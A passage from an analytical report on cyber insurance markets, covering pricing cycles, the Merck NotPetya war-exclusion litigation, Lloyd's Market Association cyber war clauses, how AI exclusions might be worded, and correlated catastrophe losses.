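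The 2019 loss ratio of 44.6% would have looked healthy to most insurers, since Trout puts the usual target at 40–60%. The warning sign was a shift in claims from data theft to ransomware, whose costs were harder to cap. An insurer that sold policies without an application form would have struggled to notice how many of its customers lacked working backups.

The data from after the pandemic are more damaging to Trout's argument. Loss ratios returned to their earlier level, but the average premium in 2023 was about 2.4 times what it had been in 2019. Multiplying the average premium by the loss ratio gives average losses of roughly $300 per policy in 2019 and $690 in 2023. If the surge had been a side effect of lockdowns, losses per policy should have fallen back towards $300. Standalone policies, which provide more cover than endorsements, made up a larger share of sales in 2023, so the risk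 itself probably rose by less than these figures suggest.

AM Best found that a sharp increase in ransomware attacks in 2023 raised first-party claims by 50%, yet the loss ratio fell again, according to Risk & Insurance's *U.S. Cyber Insurance Market Slows, Adapts in 2023*. AM Best partly attributes the fall to better security among policyholders. Higher prices must also have helped a great deal.

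The pandemic probably sped up an increase that was already under way. Schwarcz and Wolff are right that insurers' prices in 2019 were much too low for the losses that followed. Trout is also right that yearly renewals let insurers correct the average price within about two years, without the market collapsing. Trout also accepts that good aggregate results are weak evidence that an insurer charged each customer the right price.

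### The soft market that followed

Profits recovered quickly and attracted competitors. Insurance Journal reported that the rating agency Fitch called cyber one of the most profitable commercial lines of 2019 to 2023, even counting the two bad years. Maria Long, chief underwriting officer at Resilience, told Leader's Edge that security controls had been "the barrier to entry to get insurance" in the hard market. Then "a lot of capacity rushed in", she said, and brokers used the competition to get lower prices and broader cover.

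Some of the new money came from outside the insurance industry. Insurers placed more than $1.3 billion of cyber catastrophe bonds in 2025, according to Hinton. Investors in these bonds earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

Insurers have become less disciplined about price. The broker Lockton found that premiums fell by 11% in 2025 while incidents rose by 20%, and one of its executives told Insurance Times that prices were "nearing the lower end of sustainability". Many buyers also used the soft market to seek higher limits and reduce their share of each loss, which weakens their incentive to prevent attacks.

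It is harder to tell whether insurers have relaxed their demands for controls. NAIC's *Report on the Cyber Insurance Market* (2024) credits the hard market with improving underwriting and security, and says that conditions had not yet become as soft as before 2020. Some of that improvement should last whatever happens to prices. A firm that installed multi-factor authentication in 2021 to get a policy is unlikely to remove it just because policies are now cheaper. But patching takes continuing work, so a firm that patched quickly to satisfy a strict underwriter can slow down after switching to a more lenient one, and its answers on the next questionnaire may be much the same.

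### The market in late 2026

US-based insurers reported 56,323 claims for 2025, 20% more than in 2024. The number of policies grew faster, by 33%, though most of the new policies were small endorsements. The rise in the loss ratio is better evidence of a problem than the increase in claims. Most of it came from primary cyber policies, where the ratio rose by about 8 points to 57%. The ratio nearly doubled on endorsements but reached only 19%, and it fell slightly to 52% on policies that provide extra layers of cover.

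A single insurer's results can swing sharply from year to year. Starr, one of the ten largest US cyber insurers in 2024, reported loss ratios of 0% in 2023, 96% in 2024 and under 4% in 2025. An insurer that bases its prices on one good year could easily cut them too far.

Chubb, the largest US cyber insurer, reports that its average claim from companies with at least $1 billion in revenue doubled from about $2.2 million in 2024 to $4.4 million. These companies made fewer claims, about 10 per 100 policies instead of 15. Together, these changes raised the expected cost per policy by a third, from $330,000 to $440,000. If prices for these customers fell by 6% over the same period, a loss ratio of 50% would rise to 71%.

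Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026) quotes the insurer's explanation, which includes the rising cost of lost income and of lawsuits over data breaches and privacy. Among small and midsize companies, Chubb's average claim fell from $215,000 to $142,000. Its large-company figures must be based on relatively few claims, so one or two very large losses could account for much of the increase.

Prices have kept falling despite rising losses. AM Best counted eight consecutive quarters of US price cuts through the first quarter of 2026. Its analyst Christopher Graham told Reinsurance News that the earlier ransomware surge had led to an immediate price increase, whereas this time price cuts were accelerating as losses rose. The earlier increase took about a year, since the average premium hardly moved in 2020, but the loss ratio has now risen for two years without a price increase.

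British buyers have had even larger reductions. Marsh's Serena France-Hayhurst told S&P Global in July 2026 that UK cyber prices were down 7% on average and 19% for companies with revenues of £1 billion to £5 billion, which she called "a bit of a bloodbath". Prices across all commercial insurance also fell, by 6% worldwide in the second quarter, according to *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Extend Decline in Q2 2026* (2026). Insurers with spare capital in every line have more reason to put some of it into cyber, regardless of the level of cyber claims.

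By September buyers were finding the cuts harder to win, and Snape (2026), in *Cyber rates keep falling*, suggested that prices might be close to their lowest point. In *Soft Market, Hard Reality*, S&P Global Ratings says insurers might either restore prices gradually or go on undercharging for another year or two and then have to raise prices sharply and cut back cover, as they did in 2021.

Attackers are meanwhile becoming more active. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports a record 2,760 ransomware victims in the third quarter. Max Henderson, head of incident response at the consultancy Kroll, said at the end of October that every month of 2026 had brought more attacks than the one before. He attributes the increase to AI, which he says can now carry out an entire attack. Kroll sells incident response and so benefits from the trend,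 as *Every Month This Year Has Brought More Attacks, Kroll's Incident Chief Says* (Hinton, 2026) points out.

### Software flaws found with AI

AI has also added to the number of known flaws that attackers can use. The NAIC's 2026 report describes a frontier AI system that found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser before Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. Of these flaws, 99% had no patch when they were disclosed. In October, Cisco's security researchers reported that the number of published flaws had doubled in a year.

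An insurer loses money on a software flaw only when an attacker uses it against a policyholder. Software makers can fix flaws that AI finds before criminals discover them, but firms then have to install the fixes. The security company CrowdStrike estimates that attackers now take about 10 hours on average to exploit a flaw, compared with 2.3 years in 2018. Verizon reports that firms had fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on the US government's list of those under active attack, down from 38%.

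Older patching requirements look slow against these figures. About half of the firms in Marsh McLennan's 2023 study aimed to patch critical flaws within seven days. A firm that meets that target could still leave a flaw open for more than six days after attackers start using it. Insurers could require firms to patch internet-facing devices faster, or to disconnect a device until a fix is ready.

According to the NAIC's report, recent price cuts do not yet reflect faster attacks, AI-found flaws and the other threats it lists. Insurers also have less power than in 2021 to demand faster patching, because a customer who finds the demand burdensome can probably get a cheaper policy elsewhere.

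### Selling AI insurance in a soft market

The same difficulty could affect insurers who want AI users to test their systems. In the earlier example, an insurer expected the shop's chatbot to cause $16,000 of losses a year and charged $32,000. Suppose quarterly tests would cost the shop $6,000 a year and cut its expected losses to $12,000. One insurer requires the tests and a rival does not. If both aim for the same loss ratio, the shop's choice depends on that ratio.

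| Loss ratio insurers accept | Price without tests | Price with tests | Saving on premium | Cost of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (hard market) | $40,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| 50% | $32,000 | $24,000 | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| 80% (soft market) | $20,000 | $15,000 | $5,000 | $6,000 |

In the soft market, the shop buys from the insurer that requires no tests. The tests still work as well, but the discount for them shrinks along with the price. An insurer that requires tests could drop the requirement or lose the customer.

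According to Trout and colleagues, most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is already silent cover. Insurers have usually neither charged for it nor required any safeguards. Underwriters may not see this as urgent. In surveys that Trout and colleagues cite, nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

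Insurers selling separate AI policies could start from a stronger position, because they have few competitors and exclusions are removing AI from some older policies. A firm that needs cover to win a contract may have to accept whatever conditions the insurer sets, even if other kinds of insurance are cheap. Insurers that add AI cover to a cyber policy will probably have less of this advantage. If the buyer can move the whole policy to a rival, the insurer may not insist on a chatbot test for fear of losing a $46,000 customer.

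A requirement that applies to every insurer would be less vulnerable to this kind of competition. Trout and colleagues suggest that Lloyd's or the PRA could tell insurers to end silent AI cover by a fixed date, as Lloyd's did for cyber. Reinsurers could go further and refuse to share AI losses unless insurers require testing. Five companies hold most of the cyber reinsurance business, so the rule would reach much of the market even if only a few adopted it. But reinsurers also compete for business in soft markets, and one that insists on testing could lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

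## NotPetya, Merck and the war exclusion

On 27 June 2017, malware now called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to at least 64 countries. The attackers had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc, a program that firms in Ukraine use to send tax and invoice data to the government. They hid a back door in the program's updates, which customers' computers downloaded automatically. NotPetya then copied itself from machine to machine within each network and scrambled their files. It displayed a ransom demand, which some victims paid within hours, but it left the machines unusable.

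NotPetya infected the American drug maker Merck through a server in its Ukrainian office. According to the New Jersey Appellate Division's *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), an opinion in Merck's later dispute with its insurers, the malware infected about 10,000 of the company's computers within 90 seconds and eventually more than 40,000. It also hit the food company Mondelez and Russia's largest oil producer, Rosneft. The usual estimate of the total damage, from the White House, is about $10 billion, of which roughly $3 billion was insured.

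In 2018 the CIA and then the British government blamed Russia for NotPetya, according to *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026), a guide by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that Russian systems had been affected too.

The accusation mattered to insurers because property policies almost always exclude war. A war can destroy many policyholders' property at once, and insurers cannot reliably price that risk. Merck's insurers thought they might owe nothing if Russia's government was behind NotPetya.

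### What Merck's policies covered

Merck claimed more than $1.4 billion, according to K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders Focus Turns to Insurers* (2023). It claimed on 26 "all risks" property policies, not cyber policies. These policies covered damage from any cause they did not exclude, and together provided up to $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible.

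Unlike many property policies, Merck's expressly counted the corruption of data and software as physical damage. The insurers therefore could not use the old argument that wiped computers are undamaged, and turned to the war exclusion, which removed cover for loss caused by "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, military forces or an agent of either.

The insurers hired the consultancy Kroll, which concluded with high confidence that people working for or on behalf of Russia had very likely organised the attack. Merck sued on 2 August 2018, and most of the insurers formally refused to pay later that month. Many settled over the next few years. By the time of the appeal, eight insurers were still contesting about $699 million, just under 40% of Merck's cover.

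### How the courts read "hostile"

The insurers conceded that "warlike" might not fit NotPetya, and relied on "hostile". They argued that "hostile" has its ordinary dictionary meaning, and that the exclusion therefore applies to anything a government does out of ill will or a desire to harm. The phrase "in time of peace" gives this reading some support, since a government can act with hostility without being at war.

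Merck disputed that Russia was responsible and argued that the exclusion applied only to traditional warfare. A group of international law specialists supported Merck, telling the court that "war" and "hostilities" had long meant the use of armed force between rival states. A group of insurance law professors added that insurers could have used existing clauses that exclude or limit cyber losses, but had not put them in Merck's policies.

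The trial judge ruled for Merck on 6 December 2021. Insurers had kept virtually the same wording for many years, even though it was well known that governments sometimes carried out cyberattacks, so the judge held that Merck was entitled to assume the exclusion still meant traditional warfare.

Three appeal judges agreed on 1 May 2023 that the exclusion did not apply. In New Jersey, a policyholder has to show that the policy covers a loss, and the insurer then has to prove that an exclusion applies. Courts read exclusions narrowly and resolve any real ambiguity in the policyholder's favour. The judges therefore refused to give "hostile" its widest dictionary meaning, and held that the exclusion required some kind of military action. An attack on a company that supplied accounting software to ordinary businesses did not qualify, whether or not a government had ordered it.

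The New Jersey judges found support in older cases about which losses count as war losses. During the Vietnam War, an aircraft dropped a flare that drifted onto a milk plant near Saigon and burned it down. A court held that a war exclusion applied, because the flare was part of a military operation. But when two merchant ships in a wartime convoy collided because of bad navigation, a court decided this was not a war loss, even though the ships were in the convoy only because of the war. The judges thought NotPetya was more like the convoy collision.

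The weakest part of the ruling is its description of the attack as outside any armed conflict. Russian-backed forces had been fighting in eastern Ukraine since 2014, and the attackers had chosen software that Ukrainian businesses used. An insurer that could prove NotPetya was part of that conflict would have a much better argument than one that relied on ill will alone. The insurers had made this argument harder by partly conceding the point about "warlike".

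### What the settlements left undecided

New Jersey's top court agreed in July 2023 to hear the case. On 3 January 2024, just before the scheduled hearing, Merck and the remaining insurers settled, according to Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim* (2024). Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024) cites a report that the terms were confidential. The court dismissed the appeal later that month.

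The 2023 ruling therefore stands, but it applies only to one old exclusion in property policies under New Jersey law. Neither court decided who carried out NotPetya, because Merck won either way. The appeal judges also declined to define which cyberattacks the exclusion might cover, so an attack that disabled an army's communications could still be excluded. Simmons & Simmons think an English court might well reach a different conclusion on the same analysis.

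Mondelez sued its property insurer, Zurich, in Illinois in 2018 for more than $100 million after Zurich, like Merck's insurers, relied on an exclusion for hostile or warlike action. After Merck won at trial, Johnson's *Russian Warfare* suggested that Illinois might soon follow New Jersey, but Mondelez and Zurich settled in 2022 before the court decided. Forrester's *When Cyber Insurance Meets Cyber War, Coverage Becomes Conditional* puts the two settlements at $1.4 billion and $100 million. Those are roughly the amounts the companies claimed, and neither has disclosed what it received.

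### How insurers rewrote the exclusion

Insurers drafted new wording before the courts ruled. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents the insurers that underwrite at Lloyd's, dated its four model clauses for cyber policies 25 November 2021, eleven days before Merck won at trial. The clauses concern a "cyber operation", which that version defined as an attack by or on behalf of one state on computers in another.

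Clause No. 1, the strictest of the four, excludes every loss from a cyber operation in its later version. The association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 2* excludes operations carried out in the course of a war, and those with a "major detrimental impact" on a state's defence or on essential services such as hospitals and banks. It also excludes retaliation between any of seven powers: China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, the UK and the US. It covers other cyber operations up to a lower limit, which the insurer fills in. If the insurer leaves the space blank, those operations are not covered. Clause No. 3 drops the lower limit. Clause No. 4 adds an exception for "bystanding" computers, meaning those outside the state that suffered the major impact.

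The 2021 clauses also set out how to decide whether a state was responsible. Under the original Clause No. 4, the main factor was whether the government of the country where the affected computers were located had blamed another state. Until it did, the insurer could rely on a reasonable inference about who was responsible, and would pay nothing. If the government took too long or declined to blame anyone, the insurer had to use other evidence to prove that a state was responsible.

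In August 2022 Lloyd's ordered its insurers to put an exclusion for state-backed attacks in every standalone cyber policy from 31 March 2023. The exclusion had to apply to war and to any state-backed attack that significantly impaired a state's security or ability to function. It also had to make clear whether the policy covered computers outside that state, and give the insurer and policyholder a robust basis for agreeing who was responsible for an attack.

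The association revised its clauses in January 2023, before the order took effect. The new Clause No. 4, known as LMA5567A, no longer mentions retaliation or the seven powers. It also drops the rule against paying while attribution is pending, and lets both sides use any objectively reasonable evidence, including a government's statement. A second version, LMA5567B, has no attribution paragraph. But the revision widened the exclusion in some ways. The definition of a cyber operation now includes copying data, which could cover spying, and the war paragraph includes attacks in "immediate preparation" for a war.

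Other insurers and brokers wrote their own versions. Marsh negotiated its wording with Munich Re because it worried that insurers might unintentionally exclude attacks unrelated to war. *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024) sorted the various wordings into seven types and set out which ones Lloyd's insurers could still use.

| Type | State-backed attacks it excludes | Use in Lloyd's cyber policies |
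|---|---|---|
| 1 | All of them | Allowed |
| 2 | Those that are part of a war, and any others that significantly impair a state | Allowed |
| 3 | As type 2, but outside a war it covers losses beyond the impaired state | Allowed |
| 4 | As type 3, but it also covers losses from wartime attacks outside the warring states | Barred from January 2025 |
| 5 | As type 2 or 3, but it judges impairment by damage to infrastructure and whether the state responds with force | Allowed |
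| 6 | Varies, under temporary permission from Lloyd's | Until the permission expires |
| 7 | No exclusion, or one that breaks the 2022 rules | Barred from July 2024 |

Outside Lloyd's, many cyber policies still use wording close to a clause from before the Second World War, according to Simmons & Simmons.

### One attack under an old and a new clause

Suppose hackers working for country A send destructive malware to power companies in country B. It spreads to a furniture maker in country C, which is not involved in the dispute. The furniture maker loses $50,000 at its sales office in B and $450,000 at its factory in C. The table shows how much of the $500,000 would remain covered, ignoring the deductible.

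| Situation | Merck's old exclusion, in New Jersey | LMA5567A |
|---|---|---|
| A and B are at war, and the attack is part of it | Uncertain | $0 |
| No war, but B's hospitals lose power for a week | Probably $500,000 | $450,000 |
| No war, and the malware damages only office computers | Probably $500,000 | $500,000 |

In the wartime case under the old exclusion, the insurer would compare the malware to the flare that drifted onto the milk plant, and the furniture maker would compare it to the convoy. The insurer seems to have the better argument, because the malware, like the flare, was part of an attack.

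Under LMA5567A, the exception for computers outside the damaged state applies only to the paragraph about attacks that seriously impair a state, not to the paragraph about attacks that are part of a war. The furniture maker therefore has no cover for an attack that is part of a war, even though its own country is at peace.

The broker Lockton's guide *Cyber insurance: when do war exclusions apply?* takes a more generous view of an almost identical case. It suggests that losses outside the warring country may not be excluded, because they have no direct connection to the war. A court might agree, since it would read the exclusion narrowly. But Lloyd's has barred type 4, which it distinguishes from type 3 by its cover for wartime attacks outside the warring states. A buyer in C therefore can't rely on Lockton's reading unless the insurer confirms it in writing.

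NotPetya could cause a new dispute under LMA5567A. Merck would argue that most of its computers were far from Ukraine. Its insurers would reply that the attack was part of the fighting between Russia and Ukraine, which they would have to prove. If they did, the location of the computers would not matter.

### The attack on Stryker

A real case came close to this in 2026. On 28 February, the US and Israel began a military campaign against Iran. On 11 March, a group called Handala wiped computers and phones at Stryker, an American medical device maker, and disrupted its manufacturing and shipping. Mula's *Iran, Cyber War and Your Policy* says the attackers took over administrators' accounts in the software Stryker used to manage its devices, then sent each device the wipe command meant for lost or stolen phones. Handala claimed to have wiped more than 200,000 systems, demanded no ransom, and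 called the attack retaliation for a missile strike on an Iranian school.

Under LMA5567A, an insurer would first have to show that Handala acted at the direction or under the control of Iran's government. Security researchers widely consider the group a front for Iran's intelligence ministry. The next issue would be whether retaliation by hackers during a war is "part of" the war. If it is, the exclusion would apply to the whole loss, including at offices in neutral countries. Otherwise, the insurer would have to show a major detrimental impact on the United States. Systems that ambulance crews use to send heart readings went down in at least one US state. That is serious but probably far below the threshold.

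The 2021 version would not have made the insurer's task much easier. Its paragraph on retaliation would not have applied, because Iran was not one of the seven powers.

In LMA5567A and in the sample clause used by Mula, a specialist broker, the impacted state is the one that the attack damages, not the one that launches it. Mula gets this wrong when he suggests that an American hospital affected by Stryker's outage could point out that its computers are not in Iran, "the impacted state". If the attack had seriously impaired the United States, the hospital would be in the impacted state.

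Different parts of a large company's cover may also have different exclusions. *Stryker cyberattack tests insurers' war exclusion boundaries* (Araullo, 2026) reports Marsh's finding that some clients have five or more war exclusion wordings in a single tower of policies. With a $50 million loss, the insurer covering the first $10 million might pay while the one above it refuses.

### Objections to the new clauses

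Governments are often slow to attribute cyberattacks. The CIA and Britain blamed Russia for NotPetya more than six months after the attack, and CISA was investigating the Stryker attack a week after it happened but had not formally blamed anyone. A furniture maker that loses $30,000 a day cannot wait six months for its insurer to pay. Attribution is also political, because a government may keep quiet to protect its sources or avoid a confrontation, or may be eager to accuse an enemy.

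Insurers have partly answered this objection. LMA5567A dropped the harshest rule, the ban on payments during attribution, and the insurer still has to prove that the exclusion applies. Simmons & Simmons expect insurers may pay for the immediate response to an attack while reserving the right to refuse the rest of the claim. That would help the furniture maker get its order system running, but the company might still wait months to be paid for its lost income.

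The key terms are also vague. Bradley's *Four New Cyber War Exclusions from Lloyd's Market Association* (2022) objected that the clauses did not define "major detrimental impact", and LMA5567A still does not. It is unclear how long hospitals must be without power for the exclusion to apply, or whether a telephone network is an essential service. The insurer CFC (2022) defended its own similar clause as narrower than the old exclusion, arguing that it creates a high threshold where there was none before. Anderson Kill's *Insurance Companies Move to Expand Scope of War Exclusions* (2022) instead accuses Lloyd's of trying to broaden the exclusion.

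People disagree about whether LMA5567A expands or reduces cover mostly because they compare it with different readings of the old exclusion. Buyers have more cover under the new clause than they had under the old one as Merck's insurers read it, because most state-backed attacks remain insured. They have less than they had under the New Jersey courts' reading, because the new clause explicitly mentions cyber operations and excludes some losses that the old wording probably did not.

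The more basic complaint is that buyers lose cover in the worst attacks, when they need it most. Insurers accept this and say they have no choice. Lloyd's argues that a state may design an attack to make another state's systems fail, so one attack could bring claims from a large share of an insurer's customers. This is a good reason to exclude attacks that cripple a country, but a weaker one for using a type 1 clause, which also excludes a minor attack on a single firm if a state was behind it.

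Lockton knows of no cyber insurance claim that an insurer has refused because of a war exclusion. That is reassuring about ordinary attacks, including the many with some link to a government. But no attack since NotPetya has clearly crossed the thresholds in the new clauses, so this record is little evidence of how insurers would behave after one that did.

Intelligent Insurer's *Cyber war cover makes a comeback* reported in August 2026 that some insurers were again selling some cover for state-backed attacks. Lloyd's had allowed for this in 2024, when it told insurers that wanted to cover cyberattacks in a conventional war to do so openly, for example in a separate product. Falling prices across the cyber market also give insurers a reason to look for new products.

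### How AI exclusions could cause similar disputes

This history is often summarized as courts reading old exclusions narrowly and insurers then writing broader ones. The narrow readings are a fair warning for AI insurance. For example, many general liability policies exclude professional services, so an insurer might argue that a shop's chatbot provided one when it advised a customer about medicines. A court that followed Merck could well reply that the insurer wrote the exclusion with human professionals in mind and had plenty of time to add chatbots.

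The second half is less accurate, because insurers began to rewrite the war exclusion before they lost, and the most common new version covers a good deal. ISO also wrote its AI exclusions before any court had decided an AI case as important as Merck, so it had to guess which disputes would arise.

If a policy excludes any loss "arising from the use of artificial intelligence", the insurer and the policyholder could easily disagree about what counts as AI. A chatbot clearly does, but a spam filter, a route planner or a formula that scores loan applicants may not. A firm may not even know that its accounting program has an AI feature. ISO limits its exclusion to generative AI, which removes many of these cases but leaves mixed systems. If an ordinary program calculates the wrong refund and a language model writes the email about it, the two sides could still disagree about whether the loss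 arose from generative AI.

The word "use" is just as uncertain if the policy does not specify whose use. If criminals' use counts, the exclusion could remove cover for an ordinary data breach, and it would remove more cover every year as more attackers adopt AI. Courts would probably resist that result. Insurers could avoid the dispute by limiting the exclusion to AI systems that the policyholder runs or supplies.

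The phrase "arising from" does not specify how much AI must contribute to a loss for the exclusion to apply. Suppose an AI assistant drafts a contract containing a mistake, an employee approves it without reading it, and a customer loses $100,000. The insurer will blame the AI and the firm will blame the employee. The war clauses offer a partial solution, because LMA5567A excludes only "that part of" a loss that arises from a cyber operation. This works when losses fall in separate places, such as the offices in B and C, but it works badly when a single mistake has two causes, because the loss can't sensibly be divided between the AI and the employee.

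A careful definition in one policy also has to match the definitions in the firm's other policies. In September 2026 the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM described four kinds of AI loss: payment fraud with a deepfake, a data breach, faulty output that harms someone else, and an outage at an AI provider. Hinton (2026) points out in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* that they said each involves different policies but did not name which part of a firm's cover would pay. A firm has a gap in its cover if its liability policy excludes more than its AI policy covers, and if the two policies overlap, the insurers may argue over who pays.

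### Who has to prove that AI caused the loss

Whether the insurer or the policyholder has to prove that AI caused a loss depends on the policy. If the policy excludes AI losses, the insurer normally has to prove it, just as Merck's insurers had to prove that the war exclusion applied. If the policy covers only AI losses, the policyholder has to prove it.

Suppose a customer follows bad advice from a shop's chat window and wins $200,000 from the shop. The shop has deleted the records that would show whether the chatbot or an employee wrote the advice. Under a general liability policy with an AI exclusion, the insurer has to prove that the chatbot wrote it, and because it can't, it has to pay. Under a separate AI policy, the shop has to prove the same thing, and because it can't, it gets nothing.

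An insurer could also shift the burden of proof to the policyholder by narrowing what the policy covers instead of adding an exclusion. A policy that covers "advice given by employees" doesn't mention AI, but the shop would have to show that an employee gave the advice. Buyers who look only for AI exclusions could easily miss this restriction.

Proving AI's role should often be easier than proving a state's, because the evidence is usually in the records of the firm or its model supplier, while evidence about a state may be secret. But the insurer doesn't hold those records, and a supplier that fears being sued has little reason to help. If AI exclusions copied the 2021 rule that the insurer pays nothing until someone establishes the cause, the shop could wait a long time to be paid.

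In most US states, a liability insurer has to pay for the policyholder's defence if the claims in the lawsuit could fall within the policy. A customer's lawyer who wants the insurer's money available for a settlement therefore has a reason to accuse the shop of careless advice and leave out the chatbot. The insurer may then have to pay for the shop's defence while trying to prove that AI was involved.

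## Single failures that hit many policyholders at once

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $500,000 loss. It should expect ten claims a year, costing $5 million in total. To meet a target loss ratio of 50%, it charges $10,000 a policy and collects $10 million a year in premiums. Whether it can survive on that income depends on how likely the losses are to happen together.

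If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of the number of claims is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1. The insurer would get between 7 and 13 claims in about three years out of four. It should get twenty or more, enough to use up the whole premium, about once in 300 years.

Now suppose all 1,000 firms depend on one supplier, and the 1% is the chance that this supplier fails in a given year. Nobody claims in 99 years out of 100, but in the other year all 1,000 firms claim and the insurer owes $500 million, or 50 years of premiums.

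| | Independent losses | One common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3.1 | 99.5 |
| Chance of a year with no claims | 0.004% | 99% |
| Claims in a 1-in-100 year | about 18 | 1,000 |

Selling more policies makes an insurer's total losses more predictable only if the losses are independent. In that case, growing to 100,000 policies reduces the standard deviation from 31% of the average total to 3%. If the losses all come from the failure of one supplier, the standard deviation stays at ten times the average, and an insurer with more policies owes more when that supplier fails.

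Losses in real portfolios are partly correlated, and even a slight correlation makes total losses much less predictable. If the correlation between any two policies' losses is only 0.01, the standard deviation for 1,000 policies rises from 3.1 to 10.4. Eling and colleagues add that cyber losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few enormous losses make up much of the total, which also weakens the benefit of pooling.

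### How insurers limit a shared loss

An insurer's simplest protection is a low limit on each policy. Capping each policy at $200,000 instead of $500,000 cuts its worst-year loss from $500 million to $200 million. Many policies also have a lower sublimit for failures at an outside supplier. Exclusions remove coverage for some shared causes entirely, including failures of critical infrastructure and the state-backed attacks that war clauses now exclude.

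Waiting periods exclude short outages from cover for lost income. Claims Journal's *Moody's Eyes Downstream Impact of CrowdStrike Disruption on Cyber Insurance* (2024) puts the usual wait at 8 to 12 hours. If a firm loses $3,000 an hour in a ten-hour outage, it gets nothing under a 12-hour wait. Under an 8-hour wait, it gets $6,000 if the policy pays only for the hours after the wait.

Insurers use scenario models to estimate the risk that remains. The modeller imagines an event, such as a three-day failure of a cloud provider, and estimates its chance of happening in a given year. The modeller then works out which policyholders use that provider, applies each policy's terms and adds up the claims. Repeating this for thousands of events gives a loss the insurer should exceed only once in, say, 200 years. In 2024 the modelling firm CyberCube put that loss at up to 234% of yearly premiums.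 It also said that 30 of the 40 largest US and European cyber insurers used its product. A mistake in one model could therefore leave much of the market short of capital at the same time.

Insurers also pass about half of cyber premiums to reinsurers, a share Trout and colleagues call astonishing. But if a reinsurer receives half of every premium and pays half of every claim, the insurer in the example still owes claims equal to 50 years of its remaining premiums when the supplier fails. The insurer needs a contract that covers losses above a set amount. The reinsurer then has the same problem on a larger scale, because many of its insurers' customers use the same supplier.

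### What the worst case might cost

Trout collected published estimates of a catastrophic cyber loss, including these:

| Year | What it measures | Where | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Insured losses | World | £20 billion |
| 2015 | Economic losses over five years | US | $1,024 billion |
| 2018 | Economic losses of financial firms, 1-in-100 year | World | $270–350 billion |
| 2019 | Insured losses, chosen scenario | US | $23.8 billion |
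| 2023 | Economic losses over five years | US | $1,100 billion |
| 2023 | Insured losses, 1-in-250 year | US | $30 billion |

Much of the difference between the estimates comes from what the researchers counted. The trillion-dollar figures include five years of slower economic growth, most of which no policy covers. The methods also differ, since some estimates start from a probability and others from a hypothetical event. The $23.8 billion figure comes from Guy Carpenter and CyberCube's *Looking Beyond the Clouds* (2019), whose costliest scenario was widespread data loss at a leading maker of operating systems.

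Trout suggests that the estimates may differ by no more than a factor of ten once they measure the same thing, which is still a big difference for an insurer. The 2019 scenario would have cost about ten times what US-based insurers collected in cyber premiums that year, while the last estimate in the table is about three times total US cyber premiums for 2023. The 2019 scenario may just be much less likely.

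### The shared losses so far

No event has come close to these figures. The losses below are estimates, mostly from the first days or weeks after each event, except for the two from 2017.

| Event | Economic loss | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | $4 billion | $50–60 million |
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | over $3 billion |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 firms | $400 million–$1.5 billion |
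| Amazon Web Services, October 2025 | – | $38–581 million |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | – | under $100 million to $1 billion |

Verisk's *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?* gives the 2017 figures. WannaCry and NotPetya were both malware that spread from network to network, but insurers paid only about 1.5% of WannaCry's cost. NotPetya seems to have hit larger companies with more insurance, and two of them accounted for more than 80% of the insured loss.

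On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed Windows computers around the world by sending out a faulty update. Fitch first estimated the insured loss at $5–9 billion, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. Parametrix, an insurer that specialises in outages, estimated that Fortune 500 firms other than Microsoft had insured losses of $540 million to $1.08 billion, or 10–20% of their total loss, according to Insurance Journal's *Insured Losses From CrowdStrike Outage Could Reach $1.5B, CyberCube Says* (2024). The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter found that the outage affected fewer than 1% of companies with cyber insurance, and that many of those were running again before their waiting periods ended, according to CFO Brew (2024).

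CyberCube thought the CrowdStrike outage might be the largest single loss in 20 years of dedicated cyber insurance, but under its model, such an outage was to be expected every two to six years. A year later, people in the industry called it a "close call" with a negligible financial effect, according to Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on*.

The Amazon Web Services cloud outage of 20 October 2025 ended quickly. CyberCube called it the type of event that insurers had already "modeled, priced for, and underwritten" (Claims Journal, 2025).

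Microsoft's email outage was a harder test of the policies. *Microsoft's Email Outage Outlasted Common Waiting Periods* (Hinton, 2026) reports that most Exchange Online users could not reach their mailboxes for 23 hours and 50 minutes from 12 November 2026. That is at least twice the usual waiting period before a policy pays, yet estimates of insured losses are low. *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (Howard, 2026) cites CyberCube's explanation that a policy pays only if it covers accidental failures at an outside provider, and that most firms worked around the problem. A firm also has to prove that it lost income, which is hard if its staff were only slowed down. The highest estimate, $1 billion, comes from the investment firm Euler ILS. The firm still expected losses well below the level at which cyber catastrophe bonds pay out, according to *Microsoft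 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments* (Willard, 2026).

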